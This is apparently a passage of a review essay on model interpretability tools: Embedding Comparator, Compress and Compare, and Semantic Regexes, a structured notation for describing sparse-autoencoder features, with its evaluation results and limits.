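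This is a good defense if the aim is to predict behavior. If a classifier often splits its probability between sharks and whales, its user should expect that to continue, whatever the cause. The defense is weaker as an account of what the model has learned. In the "lawyer" and "painter" example, the test gives the model a name and has it predict a profession. A model that doesn't recognize the name can only guess common professions, so both words may get some probability even if the model doesn't treat the two jobs as similar. The same model might never confuse them when given a description of someone's working day. Averaging over thousands of names doesn't solve this problem if the model fails to recognize most of them.

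The team pointed out that the method also reveals little when a model is confident and correct. If the model puts all the probability on the right class, entropy is zero at every level and there is no drop to measure. More accurate and confident models therefore provide fewer informative decisions to study.

Looking inside the model would avoid both problems, and the team proposed this for future work. They used outputs as a proxy for what is inside the model, in the terms of *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a framework for comparing how two systems represent the same things. They did not check the proxy against the model's internals in any of the three studies. Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan had already noted in *Embedding Comparator* (2019) that two models can represent things differently inside even when they give the same outputs, which is a reason to check.

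### Finding words whose neighbors have changed

*Embedding Comparator*, which the team presented at IUI in 2022, directly compares those internal representations in two models. The representations are embeddings, lists of numbers that place related items close together. For each word, the tool finds the nearest words in each model (50 by default) and scores the overlap of the two sets with IoU, which Shared Interest later applied to pixels. If 25 of the 50 neighbors are the same, the two sets together contain 75 different words and the score is 25/75, or 0.33. The tool compares neighbors because matching the lists number by number is usually meaningless, since each model arranges its space in its own way and may use lists of a different length. It sorts the whole vocabulary by score and shows the words that differ most next to those that differ least, with their neighbors in both models.

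The sorting addresses a complaint from the 13 embedding users the team interviewed first. Most of them compared models by picking a few words and looking up their neighbors. They worried that they would miss anything they hadn't thought to look for, and that other researchers would accuse them of cherry-picking.

In one case study, a researcher took general-purpose English embeddings and trained them further to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The tool showed that "bore" had moved from words like "carrying" to words like "boring", as hoped, but also that "generous" had unexpectedly become more negative. The researcher found the reason in the training reviews, where people wrote that they were being generous by giving a film two stars.

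The team also tested the tool against an alternative, which they did not do for *Abstraction Alignment*. Fifteen people who had worked with embeddings compared a model trained on English books from 1800–1810 with one trained on books from 1990–2000. Each spent half the session with the tool and half with a programming notebook that came with starter code, in random order. On average, they reached their first insight after 1 minute 16 seconds with the tool and 8 minutes 13 seconds with the notebook, and they had 10.7 insights with the tool and 4.1 with the notebook. One participant who hadn't yet seen the tool began programming nearly the same overlap score in the notebook, but it was too slow for more than 40 words.

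An "insight" was any meaningful similarity or difference that a participant pointed out, so the count measures how much participants noticed, not whether they were right. A low score can also have an uninteresting cause. Several participants suspected that a word's frequency affects how stable its neighbors are. Comparing two models trained on the same books from different random starting points would show how much the neighbors change by chance.

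### Seeing what compression breaks

Sometimes the second model is a smaller copy of the first. Phones and other devices have limited memory, so engineers compress models, for example by storing each number less precisely (quantization) or by setting the smallest numbers to zero (pruning). The compressed model may be almost as accurate overall but still behave differently. At Apple, Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues built a tool for finding those differences across dozens of compression attempts (*Compress and Compare*, 2024).

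The tool draws the attempts as a family tree, with the original model at the root and each branch showing what the engineer did to produce the next version. The user picks a few versions to compare. One view lists the classes or individual examples on which their outputs differ most, and the other shows how far the internal numbers have changed in each layer.

The team used both views to repair a question-answering model called T5-Large. Its F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 90.5% to 4% after they pruned a tenth of its numbers. The first view showed the model repeating itself ("Super Bowl LII LII LII"). The second showed that the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the model within a consistent range, had changed most. When the team restored those layers, the score recovered fully, even with 30% pruned.

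Compression can also harm some groups more than others. The team reproduced a known case with a classifier that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities. After they pruned 99% of it, its errors rose by 145.5% on photographs of men, who are less common in the data, and by 64.9% on the rest.

Eight people who work on compression tried the tool for 45 minutes to an hour, with up to 52 versions of image classifiers. Five of them quickly settled on the same quantized model, which was smaller and faster than the original and nearly as accurate. They liked having everything in one place, since they were used to switching between spreadsheets, notebooks and browser tabs. The study had no comparison condition, so it can't show how much time the tool saves. Some participants also thought that having to import their own models might put people off.

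One participant sorted the classes by lost accuracy and found that a compressed model had become 22% less accurate on stoves, though it had lost only a few percent overall. Many of the affected photographs also involved microwaves, and the participant worried that the model was using one appliance to recognize the other. Abstraction match could easily have missed this, because a hierarchy of household objects would probably group stoves and microwaves under kitchen appliances and so treat confusing them as a harmless error.

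## Describing what the parts of a language model respond to

*Abstraction Alignment* infers a model's concepts from its outputs. In *Semantic Regexes*, their ICLR conference paper, Boggust and colleagues looked inside the model instead.

### Features and how researchers find them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons, the individual units that do the computing, are not natural units for people to understand, because many respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

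Many researchers therefore study model features. A model feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a particular combination of those numbers, and it tends to stand for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or sycophancy. (It is not the same as the input features that saliency methods score.) The usual tool for finding model features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a few directions at a time. If *h* is the model's list of numbers for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

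$$h\approx b+\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k d_k$$

where each *d<sub>k</sub>* is a feature's direction, *z<sub>k</sub>* is how active that feature is on the token, and *b* is a constant. Training favors accurate reconstructions that use few features, so nearly every *z<sub>k</sub>* is zero. The autoencoders that Boggust's team used for GPT-2 Small have 24,576 features per layer.

An autoencoder's features come without labels. To label one by hand, a person has to read the passages that activate it most and work out what they have in common, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of features. In automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of each feature, and a language model then scores the description.

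The descriptions are usually in English, and they are often vague or inconsistent. On Neuronpedia, an online database of features, one feature of a Llama model has descriptions from three language models. The first is "scientific texts", which might lead a reader to expect the feature to respond to astronomy. The second names a single protein complex, PRC2, and the third describes jargon from molecular biology and medicine.

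English descriptions can also make duplicate features look different. Two features in different layers of Gemma-2-2B both respond to the word "Advertisement", but one is described as "the word Advertisement" and the other as "advertisement markers". Some features have almost no documentation. *Follow the Features* (2026) found that three of the four features that mattered most in its experiments had no recorded examples to check a description against, and one of those three had no description either.

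### The language

Boggust and colleagues based their structured language on regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. They surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia, added to the language when a recurring pattern called for it, and stopped once it could describe every feature they had examined. (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues use the name "semantic regex" for a separate system that matches text by both pattern and meaning.)

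Three kinds of building block do most of the work, and a context can narrow any of them:

| Part | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact text "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |

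Parts written side by side form a sequence, and a vertical bar means "or". A question mark makes the part before it optional, so `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

Suppose a feature responds to "7 p.m.", "8:30 p.m." and "11 p.m.". The times vary, so the first part of the description is `[:field time:]`. That part alone would also match "9 a.m.", which doesn't activate the feature. The "p.m." never changes, so it becomes a symbol, and the full description is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. If the feature also responded to morning times, the second part would become `([:symbol a.m.:]|[:symbol p.m.:])`. If it responded only in television listings, a context around the whole pattern could specify that.

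A computer can match an ordinary regular expression by comparing characters alone. Fields and contexts depend on meaning, so a person or a language model has to judge whether a passage matches.

### How accurate are the descriptions?

The team tested the language on features from GPT-2 Small and two sets of features from Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini a short definition of the language and the ten passages that activated the feature most, with the activating words highlighted. They told the model to use as few parts as possible and to add a context only when all the passages shared a topic.

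For comparison, the same model wrote English descriptions by two established methods. Token-act-pair shows it five passages as a list of tokens, each with its activation. Max-acts shows it 20 passages with the activating words highlighted. GPT-4o-mini then served as the judge for all three kinds of description. These are the average scores on GPT-2 Small, where 1 is the best possible:

| Score | What it tests | Token-act-pair | Max-acts | Semantic regex |
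|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether text written to fit the description activates the feature | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | Whether the judge can use it to tell activating passages from random ones | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | The same, for the highlighted words | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Responsiveness | Whether the judge's ratings follow the strength of activation | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
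| Purity | Whether the judge ranks activating passages above random ones | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | Whether turning the feature up makes the model write matching text | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

"Faithfulness" is narrower here than in the debate about saliency methods, since it concerns only the feature's effect on what the model writes next.

Semantic regexes are less accurate overall than max-acts, the better English method, though usually not by much. Max-acts had the higher average in 17 of the 18 comparisons (six scores on three sets of features), and semantic regexes came last on purity in all three sets. Boggust and colleagues also tested statistically whether semantic regexes were at most 5% worse than English, and reported that they passed in five of the 18 comparisons. The team concluded that semantic regexes are as accurate as English, which is about right for clarity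 but too generous overall.

Part of the problem may be the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was trained on a vast amount of English but was given only a brief description and a few examples of this notation. The team noticed that it sometimes misread the grammar. They repeated most of the tests on 520 features with the stronger GPT-4o as both writer and judge, and reported that the comparison barely changed. In their averages, however, semantic regexes beat token-act-pair on four of the five scores tested with GPT-4o-mini but only on clarity with GPT-4o, where token-act-pair led by 0.84 to 0.74 on purity. A stronger model therefore seems to help English at least as much as it helps the notation. One way to separate the effect of the notation from that of the content would be to translate each semantic regex into plain English before giving it to the judge.

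### What the structure adds

Semantic regexes are shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for max-acts and 55 for token-act-pair. For a feature that responds to "54", one English method produced a 17-word description about years, times and events, while the semantic regex was `[:symbol 54:]`.

Semantic regexes are also more consistent than English descriptions. For five features in each layer of GPT-2 Small, the team generated five descriptions per feature, each from a different random sample of the passages that activate it. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, token-act-pair descriptions 12.2%, and max-acts descriptions never. Exact matching understates the consistency of English descriptions, because two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. But exact matches are useful for finding duplicate features with software, although the software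 would still miss many duplicates using semantic regexes.

The team also used the descriptions to compare layers, counting the parts in each description for 1,000 features per layer. Descriptions of features in later layers had more parts on average, with fewer lexemes and more fields. The team took this as a sign that later features are more complex and abstract, which agrees with earlier research that used other methods. Some of the added length may instead come from features that mix unrelated concepts, since these also get long descriptions. The team gave an example that combines "by", an opening parenthesis, "last", "then" and an arrow. Checking whether the trend holds among features whose descriptions score well would help rule this out.

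### Can people use them?

The team asked 24 AI experts from their own organization to work with descriptions of 12 GPT-2 features. Each expert saw three semantic regexes and three max-acts descriptions, all for different features. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not.

The team ran the phrases through GPT-2 and subtracted the near miss's activation from the best match's. A large difference means the person has a good mental model of the feature, because they know both what activates it and where it stops responding.

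On nine of the 12 features, people did as well or better with the semantic regex than with the English description. One English description of the "p.m." feature mentioned times in the "p.m." format. A participant took this to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", which everyone who saw the semantic regex included. Another feature responded to "expected to", but its English description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. One participant therefore offered a sentence about the phrase's meaning as a near miss, and it activated the feature strongly. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, describes only the wording, so it could not cause that mistake.

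English descriptions did clearly better than semantic regexes on two features, where the regexes were correct but too brief. One feature responded to days of the week within full sentences. Given `[:field days of the week:]`, many people wrote only "Monday", which activated it slightly. The English description mentioned specific events, so people wrote longer phrases that activated it more strongly.

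The experts needed little training. They read a short introduction with one worked example, and asked more questions about the English descriptions than about the notation. But the study was small, with about six people per description on average, and the team meant it to give qualitative insight rather than a precise estimate. The team also chose only features for which both descriptions were accurate, so the study provides little evidence about how people handle inaccurate ones.

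The choice of English method also matters, because max-acts descriptions are typically more than three times as long as semantic regexes, and the extra words caused the "expected to" mistake. A shorter English description, such as "forms of 'expect' followed by 'to'", might have worked as well. Comparing semantic regexes with short, carefully edited English would show how much of the benefit comes from the notation and how much from brevity.

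### Limits of the language

Short descriptions can also be misleading. One feature responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but its description, `[:field musician:]`, wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it strongly. Boggust and colleagues proposed adding finer categories, such as `[:field musician.name:]`, or having the model test and revise its descriptions.

One feature can also have several valid descriptions. Adding a Germany context to `[:symbol German:]` changes almost nothing, and the language doesn't specify whether "fruit" includes "Fruit", so the explainer sometimes listed both and sometimes didn't. The team suggested style guides, like those programmers use, and a marker for ignoring capitalization.

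The language cannot separate the concepts in a feature that mixes them. It can join two with a bar, as in `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`, but with many more the description stops making sense. The tests covered only two small models, one of them from 2019, so they don't show how well the language would describe a current frontier model's features.

Another weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both writes and judges the descriptions, so it may make the same misreading in both roles where a person would not. The scores also lack a useful control, such as scores for descriptions of an untrained GPT-2's features, which would show how much of a good score reflects something the model learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks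 with random, untrained weights.

### Other approaches and other parts

In *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues also turn features into patterns, but use ordinary regular expressions. They sorted 16,384 Gemma features into 128 groups and had Claude Opus 5 write one pattern per group from the English descriptions, then revise it to follow the group's activity more closely. A program that used the patterns to choose which language model should answer a query was as accurate as the best neural alternative (76.43% against 76.41%) and took 2.2 milliseconds. But simple word and character statistics reached 75.70%, so the result is weak evidence that the patterns capture what the features represent. The patterns also cover mainly surface details such as punctuation and capitalization, because a computer has to be able to run them without a language model.

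Other researchers have kept English descriptions and tried to make them more precise. *SAGE* (2025) uses an AI agent that proposes several explanations of a feature, tests them on the model and refines them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a similar loop for neurons, and attributes vague descriptions partly to the habit of forcing a single description onto a neuron with several roles. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to write explanations, and finds that it is less likely than existing methods to give very different features similar descriptions. An agent could test and revise a semantic regex in the same way, so these improvements don't compete with semantic regexes, but they do raise the standard that semantic regexes have to meet. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had agents write short English descriptions of neurons. A judge model using these descriptions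 distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Two other late-2026 findings suggest that neurons may be worth describing after all. Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. If these findings hold up, researchers could describe a model's own parts without first training an autoencoder to approximate them. They could still use semantic regexes, which require only passages that activate the part. They may have a lot to read, though, because inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need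 more neurons per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged.
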